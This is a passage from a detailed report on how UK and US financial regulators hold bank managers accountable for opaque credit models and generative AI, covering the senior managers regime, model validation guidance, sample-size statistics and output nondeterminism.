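- The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach occurring or continuing.

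The regulator has the burden of proof, so the law does not presume that a manager who cannot explain a model is at fault. An Act of 2013 would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. Lawyers sometimes describe the regime as if that requirement were in force. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), for example, says that senior managers must show that they understood and controlled the risks in their area. This is sound practical advice, because a manager who has no records makes the regulator's case much easier.

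The second item on the list also protects managers more than people tend to assume. A bank does not break a rule merely by refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it, but it could break one by mixing up the payment records of several hundred customers and failing to notice for a year.

Regulators can also act under their conduct rules, even if the firm has not committed a breach. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these rules require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business is under effective control and complies with regulatory standards. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, managers and other staff must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

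Which manager should answer for a model is less obvious. The FCA and the PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. In many firms, attention will therefore fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, and the chief risk officer. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that this relieves other managers of responsibility. A head of small-business lending who is responsible for handling applications properly is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the technology department. Several people may therefore have duties over the same score, which brings back some of the overlap that the statements of responsibilities were meant to remove.

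### Reasonable steps with a model nobody can read

The regulators judge a manager by what a competent person would have done in the same job and circumstances at the time. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA expects senior managers to understand the risks of AI well enough to oversee it, but not to become technical specialists.

Addleshaw Goddard takes past enforcement cases about computer systems to suggest that a manager should think carefully about what a tool is for and what it depends on, find out how staff tested it, approve it carefully and then check how it performs. Validation, the critical assessment of whether a model performs as intended, has its own requirements. A senior manager doesn't have to carry it out, but has to know whether anyone did and what they found.

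Addleshaw Goddard also describes a hard case in which a manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have warned her that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can yet prevent this, and she has put imperfect safeguards in place. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases, customers get the same result as before, but sooner. In the other 5%, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that she is not personally culpable for approving the tool, but concedes that this is arguable.

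The manager's position depends partly on facts that the example leaves open. If the firm handles 10,000 cases a year, 5% is 500 people. Her position would be much worse if the pilot had already shown failures at that rate, or if most of the 500 shared a trait, such as poor English, that she could have tested for. The duty covers breaches that continue as well as breaches that occur, so she might have been right to approve the tool in January but wrong to be still running it in June, after five months of complaints. When no one can interpret the model, most of what a manager can reasonably do comes after launch, so I expect the June decision to attract more scrutiny than the January one.

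Answering for a model's output is harder when the model changes often. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* asks what reasonable steps look like when a model updates weekly and includes components that the firm does not control. A manager's approval of the 1 March version does not meaningfully cover the 29 March version. She can at least require the firm to repeat the important tests after each change and to be able to restore the old version if the new one fails them.

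### A fine over a supplier's assurances

The nearest precedent comes from a platform failure at the British bank TSB that did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform. It failed, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. A sister company, SABIS, had built the platform and was to run it, with the help of many subcontractors. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed this outsourcing properly.

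The PRA faulted Abarca for what he had accepted as evidence, not for failing to understand the code. TSB had not properly reassessed SABIS's ability to do the work as the project went on, and it had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS and its subcontractors were ready. SABIS had written to confirm its readiness, but much of the letter concerned what SABIS expected to be true by the launch, and Abarca should have pressed for more.

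That reasoning carries over to models fairly well. When a vendor writes that its credit model is "accurate and fair", a manager can ask which borrowers the vendor tested it on and what went wrong, even if she can't read a decision tree. The comparison is weaker in that SABIS could in principle have found out whether its platform was ready, while a model's vendor may be no more able than the bank to explain an individual score. The manager therefore has to ask for test results instead, and she should not take reassurance from an explanation the vendor cannot support.

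Abarca's fine was small. It was reduced by 30% because he settled, and the regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

### What Parliament asked for and what the FCA published

No comparable case seems to exist for AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) could only consider what FCA enforcement over AI might look like, and FD Capital says in an undated article that no enforcement case has set a precedent for how a senior manager should oversee AI. Managers therefore have general rules, older cases about computer systems, and any guidance regulators give.

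The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in its report of 20 January 2026 that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess those risks because the tools were opaque. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) recounts that the FCA's David Geale had told the committee that individuals were "on the hook" for such harm. Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, complains that the FCA had confirmed this responsibility without explaining what it requires.

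In July the FCA published *The Mills Review* (2026), in which Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, looked at how AI might change retail finance by 2030. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the review left the senior managers regime unchanged, although the law firm expected clarification on how the regime applies to autonomous AI. CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that Mills found the framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as firms delegate more to AI.

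The FCA answered the committee on 19 October with a set of good and poor practices, including 20 short case studies. It found that some firms deployed tools before deciding who could challenge them, a failure that a senior manager can prevent without any technical knowledge. National Law Review adds that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. A manager at one of those firms might have asked excellent questions and have no record of them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* describes a better example, in which a firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment.

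The FCA says the examples create no new requirements, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They are illustrations, and firms must still work out what suits their own uses of AI. In *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026), Rundle, a lawyer, complains that the publication gives little indication of what the regulator expects.

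He has a point. The committee asked for a level of assurance, and a list of things that good firms do doesn't set one. The head of small-business lending cannot tell from it whether one round of independent testing is enough. But a fixed level might not suit both a chatbot that gives out branch opening times and a model that refuses loans. The examples will probably count for more than their legal status suggests, because a manager who ignores a published example of poor practice will find it awkward to argue later that nobody could have expected better. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor practices and to have evidence ready.

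### The American approach

The United States has no general equivalent of the senior managers regime. Its federal banking agencies usually begin with the bank. Examiners tell it what is wrong, and its board must ensure that management fixes it. The agencies can also fine individuals or ban them from banking, sometimes with much heavier penalties than in the TSB case. In January 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, agreed to pay $17.5 million and accept a lifetime ban over the bank's sales practices, which had led staff to open accounts customers had not requested.

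The main difference is that a British bank has to record beforehand who is responsible for what, while American investigators more often have to piece this together afterwards from emails, minutes and testimony. That is already difficult with sales targets, and it would be harder with a model that one team trained, another approved and a vendor has since replaced. The British approach makes the right person easier to find, but there is little evidence on whether British managers face heavier penalties or run their models better.

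### Sharing the work with a vendor

Vendors supply more than half of the AI systems that matter most to British financial firms. Under UK outsourcing rules, a firm that hands a critical function to a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations. The US banking agencies took the same position in joint guidance on third parties in June 2023.

A firm can be responsible for something it has no right to inspect. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* warns that a vendor's proprietary system may not be transparent enough for a firm to show that it complies with the rules. The lobby group TheCityUK reports in its response to the Mills Review, *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, that members want clarity about how the rules apply when supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated.

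Much of the answer depends on the bank's contract with the vendor. The baker's bank would want the vendor to tell it before changing the model, and to keep the old version available while the bank tests the new one. It would want the right to run its own cases through the system and to see the vendor's test results, including the bad ones. It would also need records detailed enough to answer a complaint that arrives six months later. A general right to "audit" is less useful than it sounds if it only lets the bank's staff visit an office and look at policies.

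Even a good contract helps only if someone uses it. National Law Review reports that the FCA found firms that had relied on vendors' assurances without testing them, a failure similar to TSB's. Another firm had built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when the model was retired. The contract can also require the vendor to reimburse the bank for compensation it pays the baker, but the bank must still answer to the FCA.

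Regulators can oversee some vendors directly. Since the 1960s, American agencies have been able to examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. In Britain, the Treasury can bring a supplier under regulators' oversight by designating it a critical third party, and the Treasury Committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers. The argument for designation is that a senior manager sees only her own firm. If thirty banks rent the same model and it goes wrong, every manager may have taken reasonable steps while nobody was monitoring the shared risk. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, report that Mills took a similar view, that supervision cannot remain firm by firm when firms depend on the same AI.

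### Does personal liability put managers off useful tools?

Some people in the industry argue that the regime is unduly burdensome because it holds managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand, and that a sensible manager will respond by refusing to use those systems. Their fear has some basis. The FCA's rules forbid a firm to pay an employee's fine, and an investigation can damage a career more than the fine does. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Treasury Committee appears to have received evidence that unclear standards and worry about personal liability may be holding back adoption in some areas.

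According to HCR Law, the FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect a degree of understanding from the person in charge. The standard also requires only reasonable steps, so a manager who tested a tool properly and reacted quickly to problems has a defence even if the tool harmed someone. This regime has not stopped firms from using AI, as 86% of survey respondents do. The government-published *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports strong support among firms for the existing technology-neutral rules over new ones written for AI.

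None of this disproves the objection. A survey of the tools firms use cannot count those that nervous executives rejected, and firms may like the present rules mainly because they fear worse ones. Still, the evidence suggests that vague rules cause more of the trouble than liability does. If so, clearer examples and a few decided cases would help more than exempting managers from liability.

Clearer guidance would not fix a harder problem, which is that managers will hear from the people a new model harms but rarely from the people an old model fails. In Pratama and Tseng's loan data, the logistic regression would have turned away 526 more good borrowers than the random forest. People in that position don't know that a better model would have accepted them, so they have no reason to complain, and regulators are unlikely to investigate the executive who kept the old model. As a partial remedy,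 boards could ask for the same evidence about the old model as about the new one, and require managers to sign for a decision to reject a replacement as well as a decision to adopt one.

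## What must be shown before a predictive model's output may be relied on?

Long before the default model scored the baker, somebody at her bank had to decide how much evidence was enough to approve it, knowing that nobody would be able to interpret the finished model. Supervisors use the term "model risk management" for the practices around this decision, and American regulators rewrote the best-known guide to them in April 2026.

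The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance replaced SR 11-7, from 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical and machine-learning models like the one that scored the baker, but not generative AI.

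### From a proposal to an approved model

The work starts with a statement of the model's purpose. The bank's developer might write that the model will estimate the chance that a small business defaults within a year on an unsecured loan of up to 100,000. The testers then know which past loans to use and what counts as a default. If lending staff later use the score for property developers, someone can cite the statement to object.

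A model's purpose also affects what its tests have to show. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) distinguishes models that forecast values, which need to be accurate, from models that rank risks, which need to put borrowers in the right order. Suppose every borrower's true chance of default were twice the model's estimate. The ranking would still be correct, so the bank could use the model to pick the best 1,000 of 2,000 applicants. But it could not use the model to approve everyone with an estimated chance of default below 5%, because some of those borrowers would have a true chance of nearly 10%.

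The bank next judges the model's materiality, which under SR 26-2 depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on its output. A model used to decide on 800 million of small-business loans needs thorough testing. The bank may only need to keep a model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on a list and check occasionally whether it has become more important.

Materiality in this sense mostly concerns the bank's money. SR 26-2 defines model risk by its financial consequences, and wrongly refusing the baker costs the bank only some interest. The British equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also lists the number of customers a model affects as a possible measure. That measure seems better suited to lending, where a model can harm thousands of people without hurting the bank much.

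Developers then test the model on loans it has not seen. They might hold back a random fifth of the records, or train the model on loans from 2016 to 2021 and test it on loans from 2022 and 2023. Testing on later loans is usually more informative, because the bank will always use the model on people who apply after the training data end. Developers should also alter the inputs slightly. If the baker's estimate jumped from 4% to 9% when her turnover fell by 1%, the model would probably be unstable, even if its average results were good.

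Validators, who should have no stake in whether the model passes, examine whether its design makes sense, a quality regulators call conceptual soundness. In a logistic regression, a validator can ask why late payments carry more weight than debt and whether any research supports that. A model built from several hundred decision trees has no comparable theory to check. The 2011 guidance called for published research and sound industry practice to support a model's theory and logic. SR 26-2 says that, for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

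A validator could therefore use SHAP to check whether the leading factors are plausible, or compare the model with a simpler one. Suppose the two models disagree about 900 of 10,000 past borrowers. The validator can look up how those 900 loans turned out. If the complex model was right more often, that counts in its favour. Benchmarking doesn't show why the model produced an output, so a bank could follow the guidance on this point without explaining the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned in 2011 that close agreement with a benchmark can give false comfort. Both models may have been trained on the same faulty records.

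All of this depends on people who can get a model changed. SR 26-2 keeps the 2011 guidance's idea of "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to be heard. A validator might find that only 2% of the training loans went to sole traders and ask the bank to exclude such borrowers until it has more data. If the head of lending can ignore her request, her review is not an effective challenge. The 2011 guidance suggested looking for cases where validation changed a model or its use, so an examiner could ask a bank for its three most recent examples.

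People who use a model also challenge it, but according to the 2011 guidance, they are less likely to question a result that favours them. For example, lending managers with sales targets will complain when the model rejects too many applicants, but may keep quiet when it accepts too many.

The bank can approve the model with limits. It might allow its use only for businesses with at least two years of accounts, and require an officer to look closely at any estimate between 4% and 7%. For as long as the bank uses the model, staff monitor it by comparing its estimates with actual defaults and watching for changes in the economy or in the kind of people applying. They should also study overrides. If officers lent to 300 people despite the model's recommendation to refuse them, and only 3% defaulted, the officers probably used relevant information that the model lacked.

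### Guidance that examiners cannot enforce

SR 26-2 says that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but it allows exceptions, for example when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The 2011 guidance had a similar exception for when a shortage of data or some other limitation made validation infeasible. Urgency is a looser reason, and SR 26-2 does not say which business needs are urgent enough. It would be a fair reason if a sudden recession had made the old model useless and the bank needed a replacement within weeks, but a poor one if the bank merely wanted to launch a product before a competitor did.

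The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So if the baker's bank never validated its model, an examiner can't object just because the guidance recommends validation. The examiner has to show that the omission was unsafe or unsound, or that it broke a law.

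According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 guidance, like the revised version, was formally nonbinding, but its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it. The revised guidance omits the earlier provisions for annual review of each model and annual board approval of model policies. It does not explicitly call for contingency plans in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable.

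The OCC's 2026 bulletin, *Model Risk Management*, withdraws the agency's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook as an example of a rule on explainability. It included the question of whether a model's level of explainability suited its use when the model's soundness was hard to evaluate. With its withdrawal, American banks lost one of the few supervisory texts that addressed this issue directly.

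The looser approach is reasonable in one respect. A bank that must review every model every year may spend its validators' time on models of branch visits instead of loan models, and a perfunctory review protects nobody. The drawback is that it may be impossible to show that weak model management is unsafe until losses start, whereas a missed annual review is visible immediately. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the three agencies to rescind other recent policies that, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, make it harder to criticise banks. Her letter was about cyber threats, but the same worry applies to credit models.

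In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations and that the April guidance still applies to predictive models.

### What other countries ask of a model nobody fully understands

The British principles, known as SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. They apply only to banks and similar firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, but they cover all of those firms' models. They are more demanding than the American text. Each firm must assess itself against the principles at least once a year and report the findings to its board, and a named senior manager must be responsible for the whole framework.

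Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also describe the rules in Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Canada's guideline, E-23, was still a draft when they wrote, and the final version takes effect in May 2027.

| Rules | Treatment of a model that is hard to understand |
|---|---|
| United States, 2011 | For vendors' models, banks may rely more on altering inputs and on benchmarking |
| United States, 2026 | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than checking the theory |
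| United Kingdom, 2023 | Difficulty of explanation can raise the model's risk rating, and so the amount of validation |
| Canada, 2023 draft | Validators should ensure that the people concerned can understand the model |
| Japan, 2021 | Validation of vendors' models may rest on the best available information |
| United Arab Emirates, 2022 | A vendor's model that the firm does not fully understand is unfit for purpose |

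The Emirates' rule is the strictest. Read literally, it would exclude most complex credit models from vendors, since even the vendor may not fully understand them. On a more generous reading, the firm must understand the model's purpose, data and weaknesses but need not be able to follow every decision tree in it. That reading would still help the baker's bank, because a vendor that refused to disclose its test results would lose the sale.

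Under the British approach, a bank can use an opaque model but has to test it more rigorously. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that risk ratings of this kind make explainability matter most for the models that lack it. The extra work is still worth doing if it consists of tests that can succeed, but more attempts to explain an unexplainable model would waste the validators' time.

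One useful test in SS1/23 is whether an applicant falls within the model's "operating boundaries", the range of data from which it learned. If every business in the training data had a turnover above 60,000 and the baker's is 45,000, the bank should assume that the model's estimate for her is less reliable. Anyone can make this comparison without understanding the model. The bank could also automate it and send applicants outside the range to an officer.

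### Models that set a bank's own capital

Supervisors have been warier of opaque models when a bank uses them to calculate its required capital, the shareholders' money it must have available to absorb losses. A bank can operate with less capital if its estimates of default are lower, so it has a motive to prefer a model that produces low estimates. When the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, proposed in 2001 to let banks use their own models, it warned that a "black box" that staff did not understand well gave no confidence in the estimates.

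The use test in the Basel rules requires a bank's internal ratings and default estimates to play an essential role in approving credit and managing risk. A rating system that exists only to calculate capital does not qualify. The idea is that a bank will try harder to get the estimates right if it also uses them to decide how to lend its own money.

The test gives supervisors some evidence that the bank trusts the model, but the bank could trust a bad model. The test also complicates the choice between models. The baker's bank may want to approve loans with its several hundred decision trees and calculate capital with a readable regression that its supervisor would more readily accept. The more it relies on the trees for lending, the harder it is to claim that the regression plays an essential role.

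The rules also expect results to be plausible and intuitive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite two Dutch authorities' observation that an AI model's unintuitive result can later turn out to be the better estimate. A supervisor who insists on intuitive results would therefore reject some models for finding things that people had missed, but dropping the requirement would mean finding another way to spot a model that has gone wrong.

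### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, because experience showed that it worked. Many people think banks should be able to rely on models in the same way. If about 5% of borrowers with a 5% estimated risk of default do default, year after year, the estimates are useful whether or not anyone can explain them. Experienced loan officers also struggle to put all their reasons into words, and a bank that judges them by results could judge a model that way too.

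Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, suggest that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls short of their explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would have to justify its choice, for instance by comparing the models in various scenarios. The shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the model's use would be.

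In return, the bank would accept safeguards. Staff or outside parties would frequently test whether the outputs were stable and repeatable. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme conditions. The bank would also have to be ready to switch the model off quickly if its failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers. The researchers argue that an outright ban would deny banks and customers the benefits of better models.

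For capital, they suggest allowing such models only for certain kinds of lending, or imposing a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. That requirement depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total adjusted for risk. Suppose the standard formula gives a total of 100 million and the bank's models give 60 million. Under Basel III's eventual floor of 72.5%, the bank would have to use 72.5 million. Under a floor of 85%, it would have to use 85 million, so even a badly mistaken model could not bring the total more than 15% below the standard figure.

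The floor is attractive because it works even if nobody discovers the mistake. It protects the bank's depositors but does nothing for an applicant the model wrongly refuses. The rest of the proposal depends on showing that the complex model is better, which takes more data than people tend to expect.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the bank also has a model that checks applications for identity fraud. Staff investigate 300 applications that the model cleared, chosen at random, and find no fraud. If the model were missing fraud in 1% of cleared applications, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but it could easily be 0.5%. In general, zero errors in *n* independent cases supports an error rate of at most about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

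(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The bank would need about 3,000 cases with no errors to show that the error rate is probably below 0.1%. A vendor that advertises a perfect record over 50 cases has shown only that the error rate is probably below 6%.

Default estimates are harder to test because the bank expects some defaults even if the model is right. Suppose the model gives a group of borrowers a 5% chance of default, but their true rate is 6.2%. That difference matters, since 6.2% was enough for the bank to refuse the baker. If the 5% estimate were correct, random variation would keep the observed rate within a certain range 95% of the time. The bank needs enough loans for 6.2% to fall outside that range:

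1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / *n*) = 0.012, which gives *n* ≈ 1,270

If the model is correct, 1,270 loans would usually produce between 49 and 78 defaults. A true default rate of 6.2% would produce about 79 on average, just outside that range, but about half the time there would be 78 or fewer and the model would pass. The bank would need about 2,760 loans to have an 80% chance of catching the error.

If the bank makes 400 such loans a year, collecting 1,270 takes more than three years, and the bank must then wait another year to see whether the most recent borrowers default. It may well have retrained the model by then. The 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures for models with long horizons. The bank could get an answer sooner by counting payments missed in the first three months, though some people miss an early payment and still repay the loan.

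The bank can get a bigger sample by combining borrowers with different estimates, but errors may then cancel out. The model could overestimate default risk for bakers and underestimate it for builders, yet still look accurate for small businesses as a whole. A bank that lends to 30 bakers a year would take unreasonably long to detect this from its default records.

Loan defaults are also not independent, because a bad year for one business is often a bad year for others. Suppose the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults in the same year is only 0.005. For 1,270 loans made together, the 95% range around 5% would widen from roughly 3.8–6.2% to 1.8–8.2%. Even a million loans from that year would only narrow it to about 2–8%. To narrow it further, the bank would need data from more years of lending, which it cannot buy.

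A model's track record is most persuasive where outcomes are plentiful and known quickly, as with card fraud, where customers soon notice payments they did not make. It is much weaker evidence for small-business loans, and weaker still for loans to large companies, where there may be only a handful of defaults in a decade.

### What a good record can miss

The most familiar objection to relying on a model's record is that conditions change. The 2011 guidance warned that loss estimates can become too optimistic in good times. Suppose that in a recession the government lets businesses skip loan payments without affecting their credit records. A model that relies heavily on late payments would then rate struggling firms as healthy. An analyst who knew the model relied on late payments could see the problem when the policy was announced, but one who had only the model's record would have to wait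 for the defaults.

Defenders of the record can reply that the analyst doesn't need a full explanation of the model. She can remove the late payments from a sample of files, run the model again and see how much the estimates fall. Such tests give the bank much of the warning that a readable model would have given it. A weaker reply is that readable models also fail in a crisis, which shows only that understanding a model isn't enough. Before 2008, many experts understood mortgage models well and still accepted assumptions about house prices that turned out to be wrong.

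A model can also look reliable because a rare, large loss hasn't happened yet. Suppose a model for company loans is right 999 times in 1,000. Each good loan earns the bank 1,000 and each bad one loses it 2 million, so the bank loses about 1 million on average over 1,000 loans. Yet there is a 74% chance that the first 300 loans all go well, which would make the model look excellent. Banks can pool data to see more of these losses, or test the model on invented severe scenarios. They can also limit the size of each loan. A limit is probably the most reliable safeguard, since it caps the loss even when the bank misjudges how likely it is.

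The hardest gap to fill concerns applicants whom the bank refused. The baker never got the loan, so nobody will learn whether she would have repaid it. If the model wrongly refused every baker, none of those refusals would appear in the record as a mistake. The comparison with aspirin fails here because researchers in a proper drug trial give the treatment to some patients at random and follow the others as well, while a bank usually sees results only for the people its model approved. Pratama and Tseng could count the good borrowers whom each of their models would have refused, because their data included how those loans turned out.

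A bank can partly fill the gap by checking credit bureau records to see whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Applicants who borrowed elsewhere may differ from those whom every lender refused, and their loans may have been smaller or on different terms.

The bank could also run a trial by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it made 200 loans of 50,000 to applicants whose estimated default rates averaged 6.2%. If the estimates were right, about 12 would default, and if the bank lost 60% of each of those loans, the trial would cost about 370,000 before counting interest from the other borrowers. The 95% range for the default rate would still be wide, at roughly 3–9.5%, so the bank could detect a large error in the estimates for these applicants but could not tell whether their true rate was 5% or 6.2%. The bank would also have to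 be comfortable lending to people it thinks are more likely to get into financial trouble, although at 6.2% most of them would probably be glad of the money and repay it.

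## What changes when the output comes from a generative model or an agent?

A language model wrote the bank's credit memo about the baker from her application, her accounts and the credit model's score. The bank can test the credit model against later defaults, but it can't test the memo against any later event. Two capable analysts would write different memos about her, and both could be good. If the bank used an agent that also fetched her records and sent the refusal, it would have to check the agent's actions as well as its writing.

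### Why ordinary validation fits badly

Ordinary validation needs past cases with known answers and a model that stays the same long enough for the results to still apply after testing. Neither condition usually holds for the memo.

If a model's memo gives a baker's turnover as 54,000 and her accounts show 45,000, the memo is wrong. If it leaves out that her largest customer has just signed a three-year contract, whether that counts as an error depends on what the bank wants its memos to do. Someone therefore has to write down what a good memo contains before anyone can count the bad ones. Reviewers will then apply those criteria differently. If two of them disagree about 15 memos in every 100, a finding that 5 in 100 are unacceptable may reflect the reviewers as much as the model.

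The system behind the memo also changes more often than a credit model does. The memo can change whenever there is a change to the vendor's language model, the prompt (here, the bank's standing instructions) or any documents that the software retrieves and adds to the prompt, such as the bank's lending policy. If a manager adds "keep memos under 200 words" to the prompt, the system may start to leave out facts that favour the applicant, even though the language model is the same.

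If the vendor updates its model every month, staff edit the prompt twice a month, and the bank revises its lending policy every quarter, the system changes 40 times a year. An annual validation tests only one of those versions. The bank can do better by testing each prompt edit before it goes live, as it would a change to software code.

### How much the output varies

A language model can produce different memos from the same file even if nobody changes anything. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so people often assume the output will be the same every time.

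In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues (2025) at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested a large Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, a setting often assumed to make output repeatable. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

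The cause is rounding. If a calculator that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. The computers that run language models keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many users' requests they are handling together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference decides which one is chosen, and all the later text may differ. The wording of the baker's memo could therefore depend on how busy the vendor's computers were that afternoon. The researchers rewrote part of the software to keep the order fixed, and all thousand texts came out the same, though the software ran more slowly. A bank that rents its model would have to ask the vendor to do this.

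*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measured how much model output varied on financial tasks, including answering questions from company filings and writing database queries. The study made 480 runs with five models, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature. At temperature zero, two small models gave the same output every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent in only two of 16 runs (12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%). Five models, all from 2025 or earlier, are too few to support a general rule about size, though the paper presents the result as a challenge to the idea that larger models are always the better choice. The difference between tasks seems more useful to a bank. At a slightly higher temperature, the database queries stayed the same but answers drawn from retrieved documents varied, and a credit memo is much more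 like those answers.

Identical wording is also a stricter standard than a bank needs, because one output can say "Queens" and another "New York City" and both can be correct. The bank needs to know how often the variation changes something that staff would act on. Suppose the memo ends with a recommendation, and for applicants near the limit the system recommends refusal in 90% of runs on the same file. Two people with identical files would get different recommendations 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the bank ran each file five times and took the majority recommendation, that would fall to about 1.7%. But if the system's usual recommendation is wrong, taking the majority would produce the wrong recommendation more often.

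### A gap in the American guidance

SR 26-2, the American guidance on model risk from April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", a phrase quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article, an opinion piece, objects that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns themselves. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that the guidance still expects a bank's existing risk management to inform its controls on these tools. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported in May that the three federal agencies planned to ask for public comment on model risk management and banks' use of AI.

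The agencies had a reasonable case for waiting, since detailed rules for language models might have been out of date within months. But because of the exclusion, the guidance covers the score in the baker's file but not the memo that is supposed to explain it. Each could pass its own review without anyone checking whether the memo reports the score correctly.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that fills part of the gap. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, takes its name from an executive order of September 2026. The term covers the technologies that federal law used to call artificial intelligence, so it would include even a simple chatbot that gives branch opening times. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of these tools and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

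The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The questions on the right are examples of what an examiner could ask about the memo system.

| Pillar | What it covers | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it recommend a decision, or only summarise the file? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | How many applicants could a mistake affect before anyone noticed? |
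| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Can it open other customers' files? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use | Who finds out if officers keep correcting the memos? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Could officers write the memos themselves tomorrow? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did the bank last test the system, and which version? |

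### Sorting uses by their consequences

The framework's main principle is that controls should depend on the harm a system could do, however simple or advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

An examiner can place each use in one of four tiers. According to Steptoe, the method considers seven factors:

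- the consequences of the decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- the effect on customers or on the bank's finances
- how far the system acts on its own
- how sensitive the data are
- explainability
- provenance, which includes whether the bank built the system or bought it

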